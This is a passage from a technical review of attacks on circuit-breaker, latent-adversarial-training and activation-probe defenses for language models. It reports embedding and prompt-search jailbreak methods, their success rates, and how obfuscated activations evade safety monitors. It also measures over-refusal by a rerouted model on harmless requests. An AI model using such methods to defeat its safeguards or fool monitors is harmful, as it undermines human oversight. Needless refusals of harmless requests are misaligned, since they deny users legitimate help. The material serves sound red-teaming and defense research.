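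The attackers knew about the defense and had its weights, but none of their changes exploited anything particular to rerouting. They ran a generic attack with better components, which still aimed for an affirmative opening and did not try to keep the activations near their original values. The developers' figures were therefore far too low even before anyone tried to exploit how rerouting works. It is less clear why the optimizer mattered so much. Zou and colleagues had observed that activations often grow much longer when the circuit breaker takes effect, which could leave the gradients badly scaled. An optimizer that ignores the gradient's size would cope better with that, but this explanation is a guess.

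*Accumulating attacks against circuit breaker*, an unreviewed re-run by one person, Nafis, got 18.3% on the rerouted Mistral with the developers' version of the attack, close to their 15.7%. With the modified version and 20 replies per request, the figure rose to 52.8%. Nafis doesn't state how the 20 replies were counted. If 52.8% is the share of all replies that were harmful, it is close to Schwinn and Geisler's 57.2% for single replies and compatible with their figure of 100% of requests. If it is the share of requests with at least one harmful reply, it conflicts with their 100%.

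### What twenty replies do

Sampling more replies works like giving the attacker more tries. If each reply to a request is harmful with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 is harmful is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The calculation is only an approximation for a whole test set, because requests differ. Give request $i$ its own probability $p_i$, let $\bar p$ be the average over all $m$ requests, and suppose that the attacker samples $n$ replies. Then

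$$\text{ASR}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(1-(1-p_i)^n\big) \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

If each reply has a 5% chance of success on every request, 20 independent replies raise the success rate to 64%. If five requests in a hundred always work and the rest never do, the average is still 5%, but 20 replies leave the success rate at 5%. Real test sets fall between these two cases, so 64% is an upper limit. In an embedding attack, all the replies to one request may also come from the same optimized input, or from closely related ones, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

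How far a real model falls below the ceiling has to be measured. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, 2025) ran GCG, a written-prompt attack, on 100 HarmBench requests and compared sampling one reply per request with sampling 50. The last column below gives the formula's ceiling for 50 replies.

| Model | ASR, one reply (%) | ASR, 50 replies (%) | Ceiling for 50 replies (%) |
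|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 87 | over 99.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 79 | over 99.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover from a harmful opening | 4 | 52 | 87 |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 2 | 11 | 64 |

The rerouted model gained least from the extra replies. Two of 100 requests succeeded on the first try and 11 within 50, so for most requests a harmful reply to these prompts was either very rare or impossible. In the embedding attack, every request succeeded within 20 replies. A request with a 5% chance of success per reply would have a 36% chance of failing on all 20, and one with a 20% chance per reply would have about a 1% chance. Because every request succeeded on two models, there were probably few requests, if any, on which the optimized vectors worked only rarely.

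Llama 3.1 shows the same unevenness without any attack. When Beyer and colleagues sent it the plain requests, the ASR was 46% with 50 replies per request and 65% with 1,000. If every request had the same chance of success, the ASR with 1,000 replies would have been practically 100%. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) likewise reports an increase that is steep at first and then levels off, as would happen if easy requests succeed within a few replies and hard ones still fail after many.

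Gemma looked safer than Llama 3.1 with one sampled reply and less safe with 50, so the number of replies can reverse a comparison between models. Sampling more replies is also an obvious way for an attacker to spend money. One optimization step of GCG uses about as much compute as 92 sampled replies, yet the usual version of the attack generates only one reply, at the end.

Sampling 20 replies also gives the judge 20 chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, then by the same arithmetic up to 64% of the requests that drew only harmless replies would count as successes for the attack. Schwinn and Geisler checked the judge's verdicts by hand, which matters much more for the 100% figures than for the 57.2% and 51.7%. Nafis did the same and found the judge wrong on 3 of 50 cases with the original attack and on 40 of 250 (16%) with the modified one, but doesn't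 say whether those errors were false alarms or missed harmful replies. If all of them were false alarms and independent of each other, a 16% error rate would produce a "success" after 20 replies on 97% of the requests that drew only harmless replies. A 100% success rate without a manual check would then be very weak evidence that the attack works.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026) sampled 100 replies to each unchanged request. The ASR was 100% with a judge that looks for refusal phrases and 50% with a language model as judge. The paper recommends that researchers validate their judges and give every method the same number of replies. Schwinn and Geisler's comparison only partly meets the second condition. On Llama-3, the 9.6% and 51.7% figures both use one reply per request, so that rise comes entirely from a better search. The further rise to 100%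 reflects both the model's weakness and a larger number of replies.

### Who the result matters to

The re-test shows that the developers' figures for this attack were too low, by a factor of more than three on Mistral and more than five on Llama-3, even at one reply per request. It also shows that the model kept its harmful ability after rerouting, since a well-run search brought it out every time.

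Zou and colleagues called embedding attacks an "unrealistically strong threat model", but also presented them as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities". Schwinn and Geisler agree that the attacks are unrealistic against hosted models, which accept only text and so give an attacker no way to submit the optimized vectors. They dispute the reported attack success rates, which matter because Zou and colleagues offered them as worst-case evidence. The NeurIPS 2024 proceedings version of the circuit-breaker paper still gives these rates as 15.7% and 9.6%.

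The attack is feasible on open models, but someone who holds the weights has other options that may be simpler. Rerouting is implemented in a small adapter and works only while that adapter is in place. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tests a password-locked model, which performs badly on a test unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers added rerouting to this lock and then tried to recover the hidden performance. Applying the same change to the activations for every input had recovered 99% of it from the lock alone. With rerouting added, this recovered −11%, meaning that the model did slightly worse than before, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. But with the password the model still scored within 0.04 of its best accuracy, and removing the rerouting adapter restored the ordinary lock. Rerouting can therefore resist a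 fixed intervention and still fail against vectors that an attacker optimizes for each request, as the researchers acknowledge, citing Schwinn and Geisler.

The 100% figure also can't be used to rank rerouting against anything else, because models with and without circuit breakers failed the test equally. Comparing results across papers is harder still because their methods differ. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets and inconsistent setups can make a fair comparison of defenses impossible. The one-reply figures come from only one group's attack on one defense.

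### Latent adversarial training and its relatives under the same kind of attack

To compare defenses with a continuous attack, researchers have to weaken it until some models resist it. One way is to limit how far the attack can move the input vectors. Xhonneux and colleagues did this with their CAT models, which resisted within the limit and broke without it. The models' failure without the limit shows that the gradients worked and that the attack could succeed. The original test of rerouting lacked this evidence.

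*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* instead limits how much information the attacker can put into the input. The attack can change only some of the numbers in each vector, for instance 112 of 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, and it ignores small gradients. The paper uses this limit because a limit on distance looked like a poor way to restrict the attacker. In successful attacks with no restriction, the optimized vectors had almost the same length and direction as the ones they started from, with cosine similarities very close to 1.

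This can be consistent with the CAT result. A vector that moves by 5% of its length, about the limit in CAT's training on Mistral, has a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with its starting point, and one that moves by 20% has at least 0.979. A similarity "very close to 1" therefore covers changes within CAT's limit and changes several times larger. Because the two papers used different models, these figures don't show whether a CAT model would have resisted the attacks in the later paper.

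Che and colleagues ran some of the continuous attacks on LAT that Sheshadri and colleagues had left to future work. They ran eleven attacks on each of nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B, including the rerouted model, the LAT model and a control with ordinary refusal training. None of the nine had been trained with CAT. Two of the attacks were continuous. One perturbed the embeddings, as Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues did in *Soft Prompt Threats*, and the other perturbed the activations at an early layer, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

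Every safety-trained model could be jailbroken, most easily by brief fine-tuning and by Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack. The continuous attacks were less prominent, but this is weak evidence for LAT or rerouting. Che and colleagues capped the size of the perturbation and used a single one for all requests, so that a success would reflect an ability in the model and not an answer the perturbation had forced out of it. LAT's training is more demanding in one respect, because it finds a new perturbation for every request. The test was therefore probably milder than what the LAT model had already faced in training, and far milder than the search Schwinn and Geisler ran against rerouting.

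Che and colleagues also trained versions of Llama-3-8B to forget hazardous biology and measured them on a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%.

| Method | After training (%) | After the best text attack (%) | After the best attack on weights or activations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RMU, an earlier forgetting method | 26 | 34 | 57 |
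| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 |

Text attacks barely moved the rerouted model, and direct tampering brought back almost everything. Adding LAT to RMU didn't help on any of the three measures. The last column takes in pruning and fine-tuning as well as continuous perturbations, and fine-tuning was especially effective, so it isn't a measure of embedding attacks alone. It does confirm that the knowledge was still there. (In the password experiment fine-tuning recovered little from a rerouted model, so the outcome evidently depends on the task and on how the fine-tuning is done.)

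For anyone who runs a hosted model, a more interesting question is whether a bounded continuous attack can give early warning of text attacks. Che and colleagues found that, across 65 models trained to forget biology, embedding and activation attacks tended to do well on the same models as text attacks. The relationship was weaker for an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private from most of the team. They found no clear evidence of the relationship in their jailbreak experiments, which included only nine models.

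## Attacks through written prompts, guided by the model's weights

Users of a hosted model can't submit Schwinn and Geisler's optimized vectors, but they can type a prompt that works. A researcher with the weights can find such a prompt by searching for words that move the model's internal values in a chosen direction.

Someone who only wants harmful output from an open model doesn't need this kind of search, because a little fine-tuning undoes the safety training. The search is more useful to developers of hosted models, who can use their private access to the weights to look for prompts that outsiders might eventually find.

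The search changes tokens, but a user sends a string of characters, which the model's software splits into tokens again, not always in the same places. A search can therefore appear to succeed with a token sequence that nobody could produce by typing. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, recommend storing the prompt as a string throughout the search.

### What forcing an opening leaves out

Let $o$ be the affirmative opening that GCG tries to force and $x$ the prompt. The probability of a harmful reply splits into two parts:

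$$P(\text{harm}\mid x) = P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid o,x) + P(\text{not } o\mid x)\,P(\text{harm}\mid \text{not } o,x)$$

Token-forcing optimizes only $P(o\mid x)$, the chance that the reply begins with a chosen opening $o$, while rerouting acts on $P(\text{harm}\mid o,x)$. Suppose the search raises the chance of the opening from 1% to 90%, while the defense holds the chance of harm after it at 1%. The chance of a harmful reply that begins with this opening grows from 0.01% to only 0.9%, so the model looks very safe. But the search did not optimize for harmful replies that begin in any other way.

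Tramèr and colleagues said that an adaptive attack should use a consistent loss function, one where a better score always means a stronger attack. Token-forcing fails this condition. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) shows a GCG run on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma in which the chosen opening became more than 60% likely. The model produced the opening but then finished the reply harmlessly.

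Thompson and Sklar saw the same thing on Llama-2 and Phi-3, which could still refuse after an affirmative opening, even when the search had brought its loss almost to zero. They found that the search often reached this low loss simply by writing part of the target phrase into the prompt so that the model would repeat it. This made the model no more likely to comply.

The exact words of the target also affect how hard the search is. For one harmful request, the probability that Llama-3-8B would start its reply with "Here" was $4\times10^{-6}$, compared with $8\times10^{-15}$ for "Sure". The search uses a logarithmic loss, which starts at about 12 for "Here" and 32 for "Sure". A search for "Sure" therefore has to reduce the loss much further, and if it runs out of steps first, the model will appear robust in the test.

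Three groups have run GCG with its usual kind of objective on the rerouted Llama-3-8B and judged one reply per request. Zou and colleagues measured an ASR of 2.5%, while Beyer and colleagues and Geisler and colleagues each measured 2%. The agreement suggests that the defense's developers ran the attack properly. It doesn't show that written prompts can't elicit harmful replies, because all three groups used the same weak objective.

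### Trying other openings

In July 2024, Confirm Labs, the research group of Thompson and Sklar, published three findings on the rerouted Llama-3-8B, a few days after its developers released the model and code. One was that the model was "moderately vulnerable" to attacks that used other target openings for its response. Confirm Labs kept the token-forcing objective and optimized the prompt on the rerouted model, changing only the target. The first three openings they tried were variations on agreement, including one that began as a refusal and then took it back. The fourth, which worked, skipped the agreement and read like the first line of an actual answer.

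A critic objected that Confirm Labs had chosen the opening on a single request and then evaluated it on that same request, which is too little evidence to judge the model. The attack also needed a person or a second model to write a plausible opening for each request, and the critic thought developers could easily train against that. The critic added that jailbreaks of this kind often produce replies that sound cooperative but lack the detailed knowledge that would make them dangerous. If circuit breakers force an attacker to write a target opening by hand for every request, use four times as many runs and still succeed only occasionally, the critic would consider that a very strong result for the defense.

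Confirm Labs replied that they had called the weakness moderate because the opening that worked was so easy to find. They doubted that training against other openings was easy, since there are so many, and knew of no model that came close to resisting them all. Switching the opening had also let them break Llama-2 and Phi-3, the open models they had found hardest to attack. Another participant argued that a defense against attackers should be judged by its worst case, so even a single failure is informative.

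The two sides were partly answering different questions. Zou and colleagues had claimed that rerouting works whatever the attack, and one working counterexample on one request is relevant to a claim that general. The critic was concerned with how much extra work the defense causes an attacker, and measuring that takes many requests.

Geisler and colleagues later did a little of that measurement. They used AdvPrefix, an existing method that picks openings to suit the particular model, to choose token-forcing targets for the rerouted Llama-3-8B. The ASR was 14%, compared with 2% for the standard opening. Confirm Labs' observation therefore seems to hold beyond one request, but it also looks limited, because the better-chosen openings still failed on most requests.

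### Imitating a compliant copy

Confirm Labs also tested an attack that doesn't depend on an exact opening beyond the first few words. They reported that it easily broke the rerouted model, even when they required the prompt to read like ordinary language.

Thompson and Sklar's follow-up paper describes in full how to give the search a better target. They take a copy of the model they want to attack and undo its safety training with a small amount of fine-tuning. The copy answers the harmful request, and the search looks for a prompt that makes the original model behave like the copy over the length of that answer. The search can match either the probabilities the two models give to the next words or their activations at one layer, measured by the squared distance between the two models' vectors. Confirm Labs matched activations when it attacked the rerouted model.

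This fixes some of the faults of token-forcing. The target is a reply the model could plausibly write, because a close relative wrote it. The search also has to keep the model in a cooperative state for many words, not just make it repeat an opening. The finished attack is still only a prompt, and the attacker doesn't directly alter the activations of the model under attack. The attacker uses the copy only while choosing the prompt's words.

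On AdvBench, the 520 harmful requests that Zou, Wang and colleagues had published with GCG, the method reached an ASR of 96.0% on Llama-2-7B, 93.5% on Llama-3-8B, 95.4% on Phi-3 and 99.4% on Vicuna-7B. The researchers optimized a separate prompt for each request on each model, and GPT-4o judged the replies. None of these models had been rerouted. In its only sentence on circuit breakers, the paper reports that the rerouted model did not prove robust to these techniques in initial experiments. It gives no success rate, so the result cannot be compared with the developers' 3.8% average.

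A common filter against GCG checks a prompt's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, since GCG's suffixes look like random characters. Thompson and Sklar report a perplexity above 100,000 for GCG prompts on Llama-2 and 33 for theirs. Simply rewarding low perplexity did not guarantee fluent text, though, because the search repeated the same token dozens of times or found strings that the attacked model scored as fluent but people saw as nonsense. Averaging the scores of several models and penalizing repetition helped.

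Prompts optimized on some models don't always work on others. One that the researchers optimized jointly on Llama-2, Phi-3 and Vicuna worked on 88% to 90% of unseen requests for those three models, 69% for GPT-3.5, 12% to 15% for versions of GPT-4, and 3% for Llama-3-8B, which was not used in the search. The results of such an attack are most informative about the model it was optimized on, which is a reason to rerun the search on a defended model instead of reusing prompts from an undefended one.

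### Rewarding harm directly

Geisler and colleagues drop the idea of a target reply as the definition of success. Their search looks for a prompt $\tilde{x}$ that makes the model's replies as harmful as possible on average:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})}\big[R(y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is a reply the model might give to the prompt, and $R(y)$ is a judge model's score for that reply, between 0 and 1. If the score equals the probability that the reply is harmful, the attack maximizes exactly $P(\text{harm}\mid\tilde{x})$, including both of its terms.

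The difficulty is how to find a gradient for it, because the model produces a reply by picking words one at a time and one can't differentiate through a pick. The way round this is an old method from reinforcement learning called REINFORCE. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

$$\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\sum_y R(y)\,p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x}) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})\big]$$

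Computing the right-hand side requires only sampled replies, their scores, and the gradient of each reply's probability. GCG already computes the same kind of gradient for its fixed phrase. Reinforcement learning normally uses this equation to adjust a model's weights, but the attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the prompt.

With only a few samples the estimate is noisy, so the researchers weight each reply by its score minus the average score of the others. If three sampled replies score 0.9, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of $0.9-0=0.9$, and each of the other two gets $0-0.45=-0.45$. The search then favors changes to the prompt that make the harmful reply more likely and the two harmless ones less likely. Token-forcing is the special case in which the only "sample" is the fixed phrase and its score is always 1.

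At the start of an attack, nearly all of the model's replies are refusals, which give the search little guidance. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a suggested reply to the samples, usually the standard affirmative opening. Once the model produces a harmful reply, they keep that reply among the samples too. The search can abandon the suggested opening later. In one run on Llama-3-8B, that opening became slightly more likely, then less likely again after the model had produced a harmful answer of its own. Some successful replies opened with a refusal and gave the harmful answer later, which token-forcing would never have aimed for.

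The researchers tested all 200 standard HarmBench requests, generated one reply to each, and judged the replies with HarmBench's classifier. They ran the search separately on each model, including the rerouted one.

| Model | ASR, fixed affirmative opening (%) | ASR, REINFORCE objective (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 |
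| Llama-3-8B | 35 | 73 |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 2 | 23 |

The new attack changed only GCG's objective and the way it compares candidate prompts, so the rise from 2% to 23% on the rerouted model (from about 4 requests to 46) reflects the better target. Each step took about 2 to 11 times as long as an ordinary GCG step, depending on the length of the replies. Even so, on the undefended Llama-3-8B, the new attack was ahead of plain GCG at most total running times.

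The paper's abstract reports a larger increase against circuit breakers, "from 2% to 50%", but these are shares of different sets of requests, and the figure comparable to the 2% is 23%. For the 50% run, Geisler and colleagues replaced the standard opening with the most harmful reply they had already drawn from the original Llama-3-8B, a sensible choice for an attacker who knows that the defended model descends from it. They could do this only for requests on which an attack on the original model had succeeded, and the 50% refers to those alone. This subset holds about 70 requests if the attack with the fixed opening defined it, or about 146 if the REINFORCE attack did. Half of it is therefore 18% or 37% of the full 200 requests.

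The same classifier guided the search and scored the results, which is a weakness. A search that maximizes a classifier's score can find replies that fool it, and some of the 46 successes may be such replies. The researchers published randomly chosen successes and saw no systematic problem in them, though a second judge would have been a better check. They also note that the rerouted model often began to stutter late in its replies. This didn't lower the measured success rate, which was 21% when the classifier scored 128 tokens and 23% when it scored 512. The classifier doesn't measure how useful a reply is when it gives some harmful content and then breaks down.

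The gap between 23% for text and 100% for free vectors may remain because most harmful replies can't be reached with a short suffix of ordinary tokens, or because the search over text is still too weak to find the prompts. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, since changing only the objective raised the ASR more than tenfold, and Geisler and colleagues say that limited compute kept them from exploring thoroughly.

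### Refusals of harmless requests

Confirm Labs also found that rerouting made Llama-3-8B refuse more harmless requests. On a sample from OR-Bench, a large set of such requests, the refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had reported a much smaller increase, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on requests from real users in a collection called WildChat.

OR-Bench and WildChat contain quite different requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes the harmless part of the benchmark as sensitive prompts that models tend to over-refuse. A companion set holds harmful prompts that a model should refuse. The full collection has about 80,000 prompts. WildChat is closer to what people ordinarily ask a chatbot, and few of those requests touch on crime or violence.

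A reader pointed out that the developers' WildChat results made the rerouted model look less prone to refusal than Claude 3 Opus. In response, Confirm Labs ran five models on both collections. The WildChat sample was 200 English requests chosen at random from those labeled non-toxic in the dataset.

| Model | Refused on OR-Bench (%) | Refused on WildChat (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 5.5 |
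| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 38.5 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 9 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 | 18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.5 |

So both sides measured correctly. The rerouted model is an extreme outlier on OR-Bench but unremarkable on WildChat, where it refuses seven more requests out of 200 than the original model.

Confirm Labs then read the WildChat requests that at least one model had refused. Most of the refusals had little to do with harm. The Claude models declined to write stories about copyrighted characters, or asked for clarification. GPT-4o, which labeled the responses, also marked some ordinary answers as refusals. In a few cases, the rerouted model was more cautious than the original. For example, when asked for websites with free e-books, Llama-3 recommended Project Gutenberg, but the rerouted model refused. Confirm Labs concluded that OR-Bench concentrates on the kind of request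 that rerouting affects, while WildChat mixes such requests with many others.

That seems right, if incomplete, and it affects how to read the 38.5%. The figure describes requests near the border, so it does not mean that a typical user of the rerouted model would be refused four times in ten. Such requests matter a good deal to nurses, lawyers, novelists or people who work in security, but hardly at all to someone who wants a recipe. The OR-Bench results suggest that what the model learned from the XSTest requests in its retain set did not carry over well.

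Confirm Labs suspected that the rerouted model was reacting to particular words, and found that mentioning something bad could make it refuse even when the person asked for nothing bad. When they added a remark to harmless requests that the help should be legal, the model refused many of them, including one from someone short of breath with Covid who wanted treatment without breaking the law. It also refused to respond to a person who mentioned that a neighbor dealt drugs and liked guns, while the original Llama-3 offered sympathy.

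Another participant in the discussion thought this was only a partial explanation. The rerouted model correctly refused a harmful request phrased as a euphemism, with no alarming word in it, and harmful requests translated into French. A list of forbidden words would catch neither. The model probably detects harm partly by meaning and partly by vocabulary, and rerouting probably made it respond more strongly to both. Confirm Labs chose its few examples by hand, so they show that the word-level reaction exists but give little indication of how much of the model's behavior it explains.

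Someone else asked whether it matters if a model refuses a request that unnecessarily mentions illegal activity. Confirm Labs answered that a developer decides separately where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests and how hard to make it for an attacker to cross that line. But moving the line is the easiest way to make a model look harder to attack.

A made-up example shows how much lowering a refusal threshold can reduce attack success. Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses anything above a threshold. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless requests and 2 for disguised harmful ones. With the threshold at 2, the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and lets through 50% of harmful ones. With the threshold at 1, it refuses 16% of harmless requests and lets through 16% of harmful ones. The attack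 success rate has dropped by two thirds, but the model is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

Some of the developers' gains may come from a similar shift toward refusing, but that can't account for all of them. A greater readiness to refuse should help less against prefilling, where the attacker has already written the cooperative opening, and rerouting did very well there. Confirm Labs thought the method generalized better than most defenses they had seen and called it a major step forward. A fair comparison would report the ASR at matched refusal rates on borderline requests, which neither the developers nor Confirm Labs did.

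### Rewording the request itself

If a model responds partly to vocabulary, an attacker can try saying the same thing in other words. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras et al., 2025) automates this, using the model's activations to choose the words.

The attack first averages the model's activations at one layer over a set of harmless requests. A second language model then proposes replacements for each word of the harmful request, and the search keeps a replacement if it moves the request's activations closer to that average. A judge model must also agree that the request still means the same thing, because otherwise the search could simply turn it into a harmless request. After each pass over the words, the search tries the prompt on the model and stops if it gets a harmful reply. The objective doesn't refer to the reply or to an affirmative opening.

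The researchers used 159 standard HarmBench requests and HarmBench's classifier, and ran the search separately on each of 13 models, two of them rerouted. They also tested the prompts against a perplexity filter that scores each prompt by its most surprising ten-token stretch, set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless prompts. The table gives the ASR before the filter, except in the last column. SAA is an attack that wraps the request in a long fixed template and searches for a suffix.

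| Model | Plain request (%) | GCG (%) | SAA (%) | LatentBreak (%) | LatentBreak after the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 | 79.9 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| Mistral-7B, rerouted | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 23.9 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 91.2 | 28.3 | 23.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouted | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| R2D2 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 22.0 | 20.8 |

On the rerouted Mistral, exchanging words for near-synonyms took the attack from no successes to 38 of 159. The requests kept their meaning, so the model's earlier resistance to them must have depended partly on how they were worded. This complements what Confirm Labs saw on OR-Bench. Harmless requests with alarming words get refused, and some harmful requests with milder words get through. (The two observations come from different rerouted models, Llama-3 in one case and mainly Mistral in the other.)

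LatentBreak has only a small effect on the rerouted Llama-3. Its 5.7% success rate is 9 requests out of 159, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Rerouting still cut LatentBreak's success by about two thirds on Mistral and four fifths on Llama-3. This is consistent with rerouting acting on the model's reply, since LatentBreak disguises only the request.

Mura and colleagues present LatentBreak as the only method with more than a negligible success rate against the rerouted models. This holds against the four other attacks they ran on those models, all of which use the weights (two are in the table), but those attacks may not have been at full strength. Their GCG succeeded on 1.9% of requests to the ordinary Llama-3-8B, where Geisler and colleagues got 35% and Zou and colleagues 44.5%. They didn't run PAIR, which needs no access to the weights, on the rerouted models. Zou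 and colleagues did, and its success rates of 23.3% on Mistral and 7.5% on Llama-3 are about the same as LatentBreak's. Mura and colleagues did run PAIR on R2D2, where it reached 57.2% before the filter and LatentBreak reached 22.0%. Reading the activations therefore gave LatentBreak no obvious advantage over PAIR, which simply rephrases the request and tries again.

LatentBreak also isn't tailored to rerouting. It uses the model's activations and runs a new search for each model, but its objective was the same for all 13 models and targets the refusal that ordinary safety training produces. An attacker targeting rerouting would presumably add a term for what happens after the reply begins, as the REINFORCE objective does, and could combine that with rewording. None of these researchers tested the combination.

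The perplexity filter results need the same caution in the other direction, because the versions of GCG, SAA and AutoDAN tested were not designed to avoid the filter. With the filter in place, their success rates fell to almost zero on every model, while LatentBreak's fell by only a few points. Thompson and Sklar had already shown that a token search can produce low-perplexity prompts when its objective rewards them. Their measure averages over the whole prompt, though, and a filter that checks the worst ten tokens would be harder to pass. LatentBreak passes the filter without targeting it, because its prompts are short and use ordinary words in an ordinary order.

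Mura and colleagues leave open whether prompts found on one model work on another. The method needs the model's activations at every step, which outsiders can't see in a hosted model, so how much they could do with it there depends on whether prompts transfer.

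## Attacks on detectors that read internal activations

A latent-space detector reads activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when they resemble those of a harmful request or reply, so that the operator can block the exchange. Unlike representation rerouting and latent adversarial training, it does not change the model's weights. An attacker must get a harmful reply while keeping the detector's score low. LatentBreak moved the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones to avoid refusals, and an attacker can target a detector in much the same way.

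### What the detectors compute

The simplest detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s(h) = w\cdot h + b$$

A linear probe flags a text when the score $s$, a weighted sum of the model's activations, passes a threshold. To find the weights $w$, the defender collects activations for harmful and harmless texts, then either subtracts one group's mean from the other's, as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction, or fits the weights to separate the groups as cleanly as possible. A small neural network (an MLP probe) can separate the groups with a curved boundary.

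A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A detector can monitor the features whose labels fit the behavior of interest, or run a linear probe on all the features.

An outlier test needs only harmless examples. It learns their mean $\mu$ and their spread $\Sigma$, and flags activations that lie unusually far from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

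$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

This measures distance in units of the spread in each direction. If harmless activations typically vary by 2 from left to right and by 0.5 up and down, a point 2 to the right of the mean has a distance of 1, but a point 2 above it has a distance of 4.

Concept scores compare a prompt's activations with stored directions. *JBShield* (2025) describes a detector that uses two: a "toxic" direction, which captures how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" direction, which captures how jailbreak prompts differ from plain harmful ones. For a new prompt, JBShield subtracts the average harmless activation and takes the cosine similarity of the remainder with the toxic direction. For the jailbreak direction, it subtracts the average harmful activation instead. It flags the prompt only if both scores pass their thresholds.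 The rationale is that the model can still recognize the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but the jailbreak adds something that pushes it to comply. On Mistral-7B, the words closest to the toxic direction included "caution" and "warning", both for plain harmful prompts and for several kinds of jailbreak.

A detector can read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or at the tokens of the reply. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share of harmless texts, such as 1%, and report recall, the share of harmful texts it catches.

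Detectors do well against attackers who don't try to evade them. JBShield's accuracy averaged 95% across nine attacks and five models. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024), ordinary probes trained without any jailbreaks had a recall of at least 90% on the median type of jailbreak, at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Harmful behavior on the harmless side

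A linear probe can separate all of the defender's examples perfectly and still miss harmful behavior that occurs elsewhere in activation space. For example, if each activation is reduced to two numbers, harmless requests might cluster around (0, 0) and ordinary harmful requests around (6, 0). A probe with its boundary at $x=3$ would flag everything to the right of that line. If the model would also write harmful replies from an activation at (0, 8), where the defender has no examples, the probe would score that activation as harmless because it is left of the line.

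An outlier test draws a closed curve around the harmless cluster, such as a circle of radius 2, and easily flags (0, 8). To get past it, the attacker needs harmful behavior from a point inside the circle, such as (1, 1). Every point inside the circle is also left of the probe's line, so any attack that gets past the outlier test also gets past the probe. An attack at (0, 8) gets past only the probe.

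Experiments are needed to show whether a real model can behave harmfully while its activations are inside the circle. If harmful replies came only from activations near (6, 0), an attacker could not both fool the detector and get a harmful reply.

### Obfuscated activations

Bailey and colleagues searched Llama-3-8B for what they call obfuscated activations, which a detector scores low even though the behavior it should catch is plainly present. Their attacks optimized jointly for a likely harmful reply and a low detector score. In the main experiment, the attacker had the weights and optimized a single short sequence of extra input vectors to use with every request. The researchers then tested this sequence on new requests.

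Attacks defeated linear probes, MLP probes and outlier tests. They often cut the probes' recall from 100% to 0% while the model still gave harmful replies to about 90% of requests. Attacks aimed at an outlier test also fooled probes that read the prompt, but attacks aimed at probes did not fool outlier tests. This is the pattern expected from the drawing, although Bailey and colleagues call the geometry in their own similar sketch speculation. An attack on one kind of probe also tended to work on others, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which detector is running.

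Bailey and colleagues also searched for written prompts, one for each of 20 requests, using the model's next-token probabilities and the detector's score but no gradients. GCG's search failed, and they succeeded only with long runs of a modified version of Thompson and Sklar's search, which can lengthen and shorten the prompt. The written prompts partly evaded every probe they attacked, but they produced fewer harmful replies than the vectors did, and probes that read the reply still caught some of them. This attacker still had more information than an outsider usually would, since a hosted service typically reveals only whether it blocked a request.

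Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence for written prompts in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. One of their targets was HiddenDetect, which measures how similar a prompt's activations are to a direction built from refusal words such as "sorry". They ran GCG with the added objective of lowering that similarity, and set the detector's threshold at 5% false alarms. The ASR was 81% on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. HiddenDetect caught almost none of the prompts, so 78% and 90% both worked and escaped detection.

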